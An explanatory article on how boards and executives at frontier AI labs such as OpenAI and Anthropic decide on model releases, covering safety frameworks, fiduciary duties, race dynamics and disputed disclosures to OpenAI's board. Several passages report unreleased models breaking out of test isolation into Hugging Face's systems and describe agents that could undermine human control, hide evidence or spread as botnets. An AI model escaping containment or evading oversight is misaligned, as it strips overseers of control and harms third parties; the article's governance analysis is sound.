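# Board-level safety disagreements at frontier AI labs and their effect on corporate decisions

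## Who decides on a release and what a board can do

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Executives run such a company day to day and decide what it trains and sells. A board of directors oversees the executives and can replace the chief executive. Some executives also sit on the board, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

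Most companies launch products without much debate among the directors. Frontier labs are different because their own managers think the products may become capable of mass harm. OpenAI prepares for "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A director may conclude that a model is too dangerous to release after the chief executive has concluded that it is safe enough. Which of them prevails depends on company law, who owns the company, and when the director hears about the release.

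### From the first tests to the launch

A lab's safety framework sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards they require. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which includes an appendix on who decides what. The *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a kind of threat that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

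The procedure starts with evaluations. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold, and they record the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and the finding that a model has reached a threshold is a judgement on all the evidence, not only the scores.

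The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across OpenAI. If the SAG finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it also assesses a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment and how well the protections work. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing or propose different conditions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only gives advice. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The executives also appoint the SAG's members to one-year terms and choose its chair. They can decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

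Directors are the last to act on a release. In 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an independent committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*). The SSC has "visibility" into the process, can review decisions and can require reports. The board may reverse a decision "where necessary" or order a different course. The appendix does not require the directors' consent before a launch, so the executives' decision stands unless the directors act. A reversal is much less useful after the launch, because OpenAI can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers but cannot undo what people have already done with it.

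Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the document before it reached one. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, a report for the news site The Next Web. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, apparently without publishing a new version first.

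For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, version 2 calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. By 18 August OpenAI had defined stronger security requirements and begun to implement them. Some Astra training met these requirements and continued, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. Whether this satisfied the halt clause depends on whether the new requirements count as the standards it requires. Under the appendix, executives decide that, and the board can reverse their decision.

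Who decides seems to have changed little on paper. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, refers readers to the 2025 appendix for the details. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review between successive stages of a model's life. It says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, so the wording leaves open which ones reach a director.

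### Training, internal use, limited release and public release

The term "release" can cover four different decisions. A lab decides whether to train a model or continue training it, and whether to deploy it internally for use by its own staff and systems. It also decides whether to make a limited release, in which only selected customers or testers get the model or its riskier functions, and whether to make a public one.

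Astra went through all four within about a month. In August OpenAI kept part of the training on hold and required monitoring whenever Astra had tools to execute code or act on other systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reserved the advanced cyber functions for testers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use.

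An AI model can cause harm before its public release. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A director whose only power was to block a launch could not have used it to stop the break-in. Constantin reported that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do. If the executives did not know what the model could do, the board could hardly have known.

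Training also moves faster than a board can. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, automated detectors page the safety, security and research teams about any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A committee of part-time directors cannot take part in a decision made that quickly, but its members can ask beforehand what the rule is and afterwards whether the teams followed it.

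OpenAI's written procedure also covers some unreleased models. It applies to significant agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. It can also apply to a mid-training checkpoint if forecasts suggest a severe risk. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

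### Five powers, from a question to a dismissal

A board's mildest power is to demand information. This doesn't stop a release, but the board's other powers are hard to use well without it. OpenAI's directors can require reports from the executives, and since the company documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, they could ask to see the SAG's advice alongside the decision. This power is limited because executives and their staff write the reports, so directors have to know enough to notice an omission.

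A board may also approve policy. If directors must approve the safety framework, they can set its thresholds before the expected revenue from a particular model is at stake. OpenAI's directors seem to have less power than this. Changes to the *Preparedness Framework* follow the ordinary procedure, in which the SAG recommends and the executives decide. OpenAI says that material updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework* go to the SSC "for oversight", but does not mention approval. The right to amend matters a lot because whoever holds it can move a threshold when a model approaches it. Even without an amendment, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

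A board may also have the power to delay or halt a release, which at OpenAI both the board and the SSC hold. Using it affects the model directly, but it makes customers wait while competitors carry on. The directors must also say what would satisfy them, a technical question they may need the executives' own staff to answer. The power is of no use if they learn of the launch too late.

Replacing directors is slower and less direct than dismissing an executive, but a new majority can vote differently on every later decision. The power to replace them often lies outside the board, with shareholders or another body named in the company's founding documents. It can also make a board less cautious, since someone with influence over appointments can replace a sceptical director as easily as a compliant one.

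A board's last resort is to remove the chief executive. This takes one vote, but it does not by itself stop a model's release, because the successor may go ahead with it. Removal is also the decision where a board's formal authority (the legal right to decide) can differ most from its real authority (effective control over what is decided). For example, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within days.

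### Whom the directors serve

A lab's form of ownership determines who can appoint and dismiss its directors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells OpenAI's models, and it appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and the financially disinterested trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of its directors. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company, and so answers to its parent. Meta and xAI are controlled by their founders, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

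The directors of all these companies have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation and its purpose. This means they must inform themselves before they decide (care) and put the organisation's interests ahead of their own (loyalty). In an ordinary American company the purpose is, roughly, the long-run value of the business to its shareholders. Directors can still refuse to ship a dangerous product, since lawsuits and a ruined reputation hurt shareholders too. But a director who wants to hold back a profitable model to protect people who will never be customers or plaintiffs has to present that decision as good for the business.

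A public benefit corporation (PBC) removes that difficulty. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit stated in its charter and the interests of the people it affects. Directors may therefore give up revenue for safety and say so openly, but the form does much less to compel them to do so. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic, courts defer to a balancing decision that informed and disinterested directors made in good faith, and only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally 2 per cent, can sue over the balance. Members of the public harmed by a model cannot enforce the duty. The directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general can hold them to it.

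### What directors and executives disagree about

A "safety disagreement" on a board can be about how dangerous a model is. Honest, well-informed directors can still disagree about this because the evidence is incomplete. In 2026, for example, OpenAI took more than three weeks to move from the view that Astra might be Critical to the view that it was. More testing can narrow such a dispute, and delaying the release allows time for the tests.

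The disagreement can also be about whether the executives told the board the truth. More tests don't resolve this, because directors who distrust the person reporting the results have reason to doubt the results too. The remedies are an independent investigation or a new chief executive. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 cited a lack of candour and did not claim that any particular model was unsafe.

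The parties may also disagree about who has the right to decide, such as whether a new product needed a safety review or whether the nonprofit's directors can overrule the company's. Charters, contracts and sometimes courts settle this. In practice, the three kinds of disagreement get mixed up. An executive who thinks a launch is outside the board's authority will probably not tell the board much about it, and a director who finds out later may describe the same episode as recklessness, deceit or a breach of procedure.

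### What outsiders can see

Board minutes are private, so the public record consists of company publications, filings with regulators and courts, news reports, and sworn testimony.

Company documents are better evidence of the rules than of how people apply them, and the release procedure described above is OpenAI's own account. The company's August post on the training pauses used "we" throughout and mentioned neither the board nor the SSC, so directors may have ordered the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards. When OpenAI withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions no role for the board in that decision either.

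Press reports go beyond such statements, but they often rest on unnamed sources, and companies contest them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An outsider cannot tell from the two claims how much changed.

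Most of the sworn testimony comes from one case, Musk v. Altman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and other executives in 2024. He alleged that they had violated the company's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. The case was tried in federal court in California in April and May 2026. Musk testified for three days, and later witnesses included Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft.

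Such testimony has advantages over a press interview because witnesses face penalties for lying and opposing lawyers cross-examine them. But Musk's side called many of the witnesses and chose what to ask them, Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and some of the events had happened years earlier. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, excluded the breach of fiduciary duty claim before the trial and ruled during it that existential risk was outside its scope. On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The verdict therefore didn't resolve any question about safety, and no court has made a finding on the testimony about OpenAI's board.

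## Why directors and executives judge the same risk differently

Directors and executives can trust each other, read the same test results and still disagree about whether to release a model. They may count different losses, because a company pays for only part of the harm its model could do. They may also disagree about how likely that harm is, or about how rivals would react if the company waited.

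### A month's delay in numbers

In this invented example, a company has a model ready to launch, and another month of safety work would cost it 2 billion dollars. If it launches now, the probability of a serious accident is 0.5 per cent. The extra month would cut that to 0.3 per cent. An accident would cost 2 trillion dollars, of which the company would bear 5 per cent, or 100 billion, and other people would bear the rest.

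The delay is worth the fall in the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss. The probability falls by 0.2 percentage points. The company would lose 100 billion, so the delay is worth 0.2 billion to it. That is a tenth of the 2 billion the delay costs, so the company releases. But the full loss to society would be 2 trillion, which makes the delay worth 4 billion. That is twice the cost, so society would wait.

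The same figures give a break-even probability, above which it is better to wait. Someone who counts the whole loss should wait if 40 per cent of the probability, multiplied by 2 trillion dollars, exceeds 2 billion dollars. Their break-even is therefore 2 ÷ (0.4 × 2,000) = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent. For someone who counts only the company's share of the loss, it is 5 per cent, twenty times as high. So two people who both put the risk at 1 per cent could disagree about whether to launch.

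Now suppose that a less careful rival would use the month to rush out its own model, adding 0.15 percentage points to the probability of an equally costly accident. The delay then cuts the total probability by only 0.05 points, which is worth 1 billion dollars. Releasing is again the better choice, even for someone who counts the whole loss. If the rival added exactly 0.1 points, releasing and delaying would be equally good.

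| What the decision-maker counts | Fall in probability from delay | Expected saving | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's share of the loss | 0.2 points | 0.2 billion | 2 billion | Release |
| The whole loss | 0.2 points | 4 billion | 2 billion | Wait |
| The whole loss, with a less careful rival | 0.05 points | 1 billion | 2 billion | Release |

The calculation leaves out the benefits users lose while they wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. But some of the company's 2 billion may be revenue that moves to a competitor, which is no loss to society. The company may also learn during the extra month that the model is more dangerous than anyone thought.

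Irreversible harm is harder to include in an expected-value calculation, which treats a 0.5 per cent chance of losing 2 trillion dollars as equal to a certain loss of 10 billion. An economy can recover from losing 10 billion, but humanity cannot recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. A director who gives such outcomes extra weight may want to wait even when the probability is well below 0.25 per cent.

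### Who bears the loss

The 5 per cent is arbitrary, but any company has a gap of this kind, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. The Hugging Face break-in was a small real example, in which OpenAI's tests harmed another company.

Executives may have good reasons to take money from investors who want a return. In Musk v. Altman, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But investors share in any profits and can lose no more than their stake, even if a model causes a disaster.

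Even a lab that a catastrophe would ruin has too little reason to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that would all lose their future profits in a catastrophe. Each lab counts only a third of the damage its own speed threatens, because the other two-thirds falls on its rivals. The model leaves out losses to the public, and including them would make each lab's share of the total damage even smaller.

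### The split at OpenAI, 2020 to 2021

When Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, one of the issues was whom an AI company should serve. Accounts differ on how much this issue mattered.

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. It said he and "a handful" of colleagues planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The announcement mentions no quarrel and quotes Amodei telling staff that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year. Mira Murati, who took charge of research, product and partnerships, said products let the company gain experience with safe deployment.

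Amodei's later accounts are harsher. In one, reported by The Decoder, he said he led the work on GPT-3 but others at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and release strategy. He said he had also come to doubt that the leadership was sincere. In a June 2026 interview, Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman*, he said the two sides had disagreed about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", and that he left because he no longer trusted the people he worked for.

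A Wall Street Journal account, republished by To Vima, also describes disputes over power and credit. It is based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. When Altman asked Amodei to stay, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. Nearly a dozen other employees left with him.

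Both sides had reasons to keep the 2020 announcement polite, and by 2026 Amodei was running a competitor to OpenAI. The memo dates from the time of the split, but the public knows it only through the Journal's reporting. Together, these sources support the view that the two sides disagreed about the company's purpose. They are much weaker evidence of a disagreement over any particular model, since neither OpenAI's announcement nor the Journal's account mentions one that Amodei wanted to hold back.

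### How likely the harm is

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He called these figures subjective beliefs and did not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates.

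Christiano thinks AI systems may fully automate AI research in several months to several years. Better systems would then help build still better ones. Six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than all the time since the Transformer, the nearly decade-old design behind today's language models. Labs also train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead an agent to undermine human control and hide the evidence. Christiano believes recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical possibility.

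These estimates cover the whole industry, so a director can't apply them directly to one launch. But a launch that accounted for a sixteenth of the 4 per cent risk would reach the break-even of 0.25 per cent in the invented example. Christiano also has in mind a much larger loss than 2 trillion dollars, since he thinks most people could die.

He wrote that developers can do a lot by themselves, including slowing down when necessary, sharing evidence about risk and working towards common standards. He thinks that reaching an acceptable level of risk would also take coordination within and between countries, but he did not conclude that OpenAI should stop. His joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and he wanted outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

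Amodei is alarmed by much of the same evidence. He thinks that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet within 6 to 12 months. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he also argues that the risks depend on developers' choices, and that the right choices can make them "very small". Some of his own staff are less hopeful. After one Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning, a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

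Others believe the warnings are overstated. CBS News reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, said that caution was warranted but that the warnings were "becoming a panic". He wanted AI companies to manage safety risks themselves. Both men have an interest in faster development, since Huang sells chips to the labs and Sacks invests in technology, but they could still be right. If the probability of disaster is tiny, release can be the better choice even for someone who counts the whole loss.

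Evidence can't settle this quickly, because nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control, so there is no past frequency to consult. Gan cites estimates ranging from medians of 5 to 10 per cent, in surveys of AI researchers, to 75 per cent for very fast development with almost no safety effort. Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Incidents don't settle it either. Amodei treats the Hugging Face break-in as a warning because the agents' behaviour would have been much more dangerous in a stronger model, but he points out that it is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

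### What rivals will do

Executives who take the danger seriously give several reasons for continuing. Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he now wants slower progress. Altman replied that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes. But according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow the race on their own.

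The race between AI companies resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would rather they both slowed down. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies may keep racing even after the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

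*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. When it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, and a company that gets too far ahead of safety research pauses. In between, both racing and pausing are stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A director who expects the other company to show restraint and an executive who expects it to race could therefore want different decisions even if they agree about the danger. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

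Losing ground may also change how people choose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices depended on the state of the race, not on the level of risk or the participants' own attitudes to risk. A simplified game is only weak evidence about executives, but it suggests that a director should check whether a proposal to launch is based on new safety results or on a competitor's announcement.

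### Must a careful lab stay at the frontier?

Anthropic justifies its existence partly by claiming that rivals will advance anyway. Amodei also argues that a careful lab can make the whole industry safer by publishing methods that others adopt and by attracting staff who care about safety, which pushes competitors to match it. He writes that this "race to the top" works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

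That admission weakens the argument's key assumption that rivals would reach the same capabilities at about the same time whatever the careful lab did. Critics writing in Lawfare point out that companies quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer one another's AI, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a lab that launches early helps create the competitive pressure it says it is responding to.

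The lab must also be significantly safer than whoever would take its place, and every lab has a motive to believe that it is. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has also had incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe.

For a race to the top to work, one lab's example must also influence the others. Amodei says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic, those companies almost always take more interest in it. This is plausible, but he is describing his own company. *Don't rely on a race to the top* observes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. Anthropic may have influenced Meta, but influence that slow would not help with a model due out next month. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a 2023 paper comparing the restraint OpenAI and Anthropic showed in their launches.

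A lead helps only if the lab is willing to give it up. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and also profit from the slowdown.

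The argument is strongest when a less careful rival is close behind and would take the lab's customers if it waited. It is weaker when the lab has a long lead, or when rivals would respond to its restraint by slowing down too. Formal models differ on how rivals would respond. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals should slow down if a company can credibly commit to caution. Gan finds a partial effect. In his main scenario, three racing labs each devote 50 per cent of their computing power to research and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one lab almost stops its research, the others cut theirs to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. A rule that held all three to the same low level would reduce it to 6 per cent.

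Gan's restrained lab therefore achieves only about 27 per cent of what the common rule would, but it does make the world safer, so restraint does not backfire in this scenario. However, Gan chose the numbers for illustration. The argument from competition also relies on a less careful rival, and the scenario has none because all the labs are equally dangerous at a given speed.

Even where the argument holds, it can justify any single release. There is usually some rival close behind, one launch adds little to the total risk, and the lab can always plan to use its lead later. Suppose the company in the invented example faces the same choice twenty times and each time releases because of the rival. Each decision looks right by itself, but if each launch carries a 0.5 per cent risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident over twenty independent launches is nearly 10 per cent.

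The rival can make the same calculation and release too. If both waited, the extra 0.15 points would disappear, and each delay would again save 4 billion dollars at a cost of 2 billion. Amodei's plan therefore combines steps that Anthropic can take alone with limits on the pace of progress that need agreement across the industry.

Staying at the frontier doesn't require launching every model publicly, since internal use or a limited release may be enough. An executive who wants to launch now has to show that the lab would fall behind without the revenue, and Altman's testimony about the cost of AI doesn't show that for any particular month. Directors can ask which test result would make the executives hold the model back even if a competitor launched first. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but one model's test results are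 unlikely to lead it to that conclusion about AI as a whole.

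## What directors are told and what they are not

A director who asks which test result would stop a launch still has to learn from the executives what the test found. Most directors have full-time jobs elsewhere and meet only a few times a year. Executives can keep such a board uninformed without lying, by leaving out events that the directors have no reason to suspect.

Directors of a frontier lab can't easily check for themselves whether an unreleased model is dangerous. A director of a supermarket chain can inspect a shop, but using the model for an afternoon would reveal little. A director would need to know how the staff tested it, what the tests could have missed, and what the model has already done inside the company.

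### Why a stricter board can know less

A chief executive can have a reason to withhold information even when there is no wrongdoing to hide. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, derive this from the two jobs of an American board, advising the chief executive and monitoring him. Monitoring here means that directors take part in decisions and sometimes impose their own. Directors need facts about the company for both jobs, and they get most of them from the chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice but makes it easier for the directors to overrule him.

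In the model in Adams and Ferreira's 2005 working paper, shareholders first elect a board with a degree of independence between 0 and 1. The company then faces an unusual decision about which of many possible projects to choose. With probability *c*, only the chief executive learns the facts about the company that bear on the choice, and he decides whether to tell the directors. Otherwise, the directors learn the facts too.

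The directors next gather some information of their own and decide how intensively to monitor. A more independent board monitors harder, because its members' careers depend less on the chief executive. With probability *π* the monitoring succeeds and the directors impose the project they prefer. Otherwise the chief executive chooses the project and the directors can only advise him. They may slant their advice to steer him, but they do so less the more their interests match his.

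An example with invented numbers shows why a chief executive might share facts with a friendly board. Suppose a decision is worth 10 to him if he keeps control of it, 13 if he also gets good advice by sharing the facts, and nothing if the directors overrule him. They overrule him 10 per cent of the time if he shares the facts and 5 per cent if he doesn't. Sharing is worth 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 to him and silence is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so he shares.

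A strict board overrules the chief executive 50 per cent of the time if it has the facts and 20 per cent if it doesn't. Sharing the facts is therefore worth 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 to him and withholding them is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so he withholds them. The strict board still overrules him twice as often as the friendly one, but with less information about whether it is right.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may do better with a friendlier board. Punishing executives for withholding information is difficult, because part-time directors may not know what they are missing. Another option is to have different people advise and monitor executives, since an executive risks less by confiding in advisers who cannot overrule him. Companies in several European countries have a separate supervisory board, and Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can partly serve the same purpose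 on an American board.

The argument for a friendly board is weaker at a frontier lab. Adams and Ferreira ask what is best for shareholders, who gain from good advice and bear the losses from bad projects. If most of the harm would fall on other people, those people may be better off with a less informed board that sometimes intervenes than with a well-informed one that almost never does. The argument also assumes that the chief executive wants the board's advice. If he thinks part-time directors have nothing to teach him about AI, sharing information with the friendly board in the example is worth 9 to him and staying silent is worth 9.5, so he tells neither board anything.

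Wintoki (2019) writes that studies of large panels of companies generally find no systematic relation between board independence and performance. This is compatible with the theory, in which the best degree of independence varies between companies. But those studies measure company performance, not what directors knew, so they don't test the claim about disclosure.

A board that wants to be both strict and well informed therefore needs sources the chief executive does not control, which in the model means reducing *c*.

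### Four disputed episodes at OpenAI

Former OpenAI directors and staff say that on four occasions in 2022 and 2023, directors or senior staff received wrong information or none. The evidence is much stronger for some of these occasions than for others.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time of the launch, said in a May 2024 interview on a TED podcast that the board was not told in advance and learned of the launch on Twitter. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, and Larry Summers, then a director, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and had built it on GPT-3.5, a model already available for more than eight months. This is a reason for not notifying the board, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that the board was not told.

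The executives may have thought the launch too minor to mention, since few people expected a chat window on an existing model to become one of the fastest-growing products ever. But executives can misjudge what is important enough to tell the board, even in good faith, which is the weakness of leaving the decision to them. Even a rule that directors must hear about every new model would not have covered ChatGPT, because the model already existed.

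The next dispute concerns the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before deployment. It was not a board of directors. Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk's side in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's report, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it.

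Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and had to know that people were following its safety processes reliably. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. That comparison may have helped OpenAI with the jury, but it is irrelevant to what happened in India.

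Microsoft told The New York Times in June 2024 that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. It then corrected itself, saying that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model before the DSB approved them.

Campbell's testimony is evidence of a skipped review, but she was not a director, so it doesn't show what anyone told the board. The public depends on *The Optimist* (2025), a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, for that account. Hagey writes that the independent directors found out about the skipped review when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

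Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about another review in a recorded deposition played for the jury. She said Altman was not truthful about whether a new model had to go to the DSB, according to *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle. Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. In Hagey's account, Altman told Murati that the legal department considered a review unnecessary, but the company's top lawyer contradicted this when she asked him.

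Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer was answering a hypothetical, so his answer is not evidence that Altman did this. Axios reported that when Altman testified later, Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Toner and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever to attack his credibility. Axios described the exchange in general terms and did not report any answer from Altman about GPT-4 Turbo.

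Murati was an executive, so if Altman misled her, that alone did not mislead the board. But directors who later asked her whether the model had passed its reviews could have got a wrong answer that she believed was true.

The remaining episode comes from Hagey's reporting, not from the trial. In Hagey's account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. In her podcast interview, Toner claimed more broadly that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Taylor and Summers replied that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They joined the board after these events, so they could speak only for their own time on it.

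If that account is right, Toner caught the error because she asked for the underlying record rather than another assurance. This works only when a director knows that a record should exist. In the other three episodes, either the directors had nothing to ask about or the false statement went to someone else.

Under Adams and Ferreira's model, Altman had a motive to tell OpenAI's independent directors less because they could dismiss him. That motive could account for a misstatement about features that a director was already questioning. It is a weaker explanation for not telling the directors about the ChatGPT launch, because the executives had no particular reason to expect them to stop it. Carelessness or a crowded agenda would explain that omission just as well.

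Another former director, Tasha McCauley, said in a video deposition that OpenAI's structure depended on its leadership keeping directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Those doubts contributed to the board's vote to remove Altman in November 2023.

### The legal duty to find out

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings central risks to their attention, so they cannot always excuse themselves by saying that nobody told them. The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company whose payments to doctors broke federal law on referrals. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf in 1994, soon after a federal indictment. Caremark later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements.

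Caremark's board had more safeguards than the other two boards discussed here. It had an ethics guide, internal audits and advice from outside accountants, but none of these caught the payments in time. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery thought the directors had probably not breached their duty, and he approved a settlement under which they paid nothing. But he wrote that directors would be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. He called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on.

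The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test in 2006. Directors breach their duty if they make no effort to create a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. The court treated both as disloyalty. A Delaware company may protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

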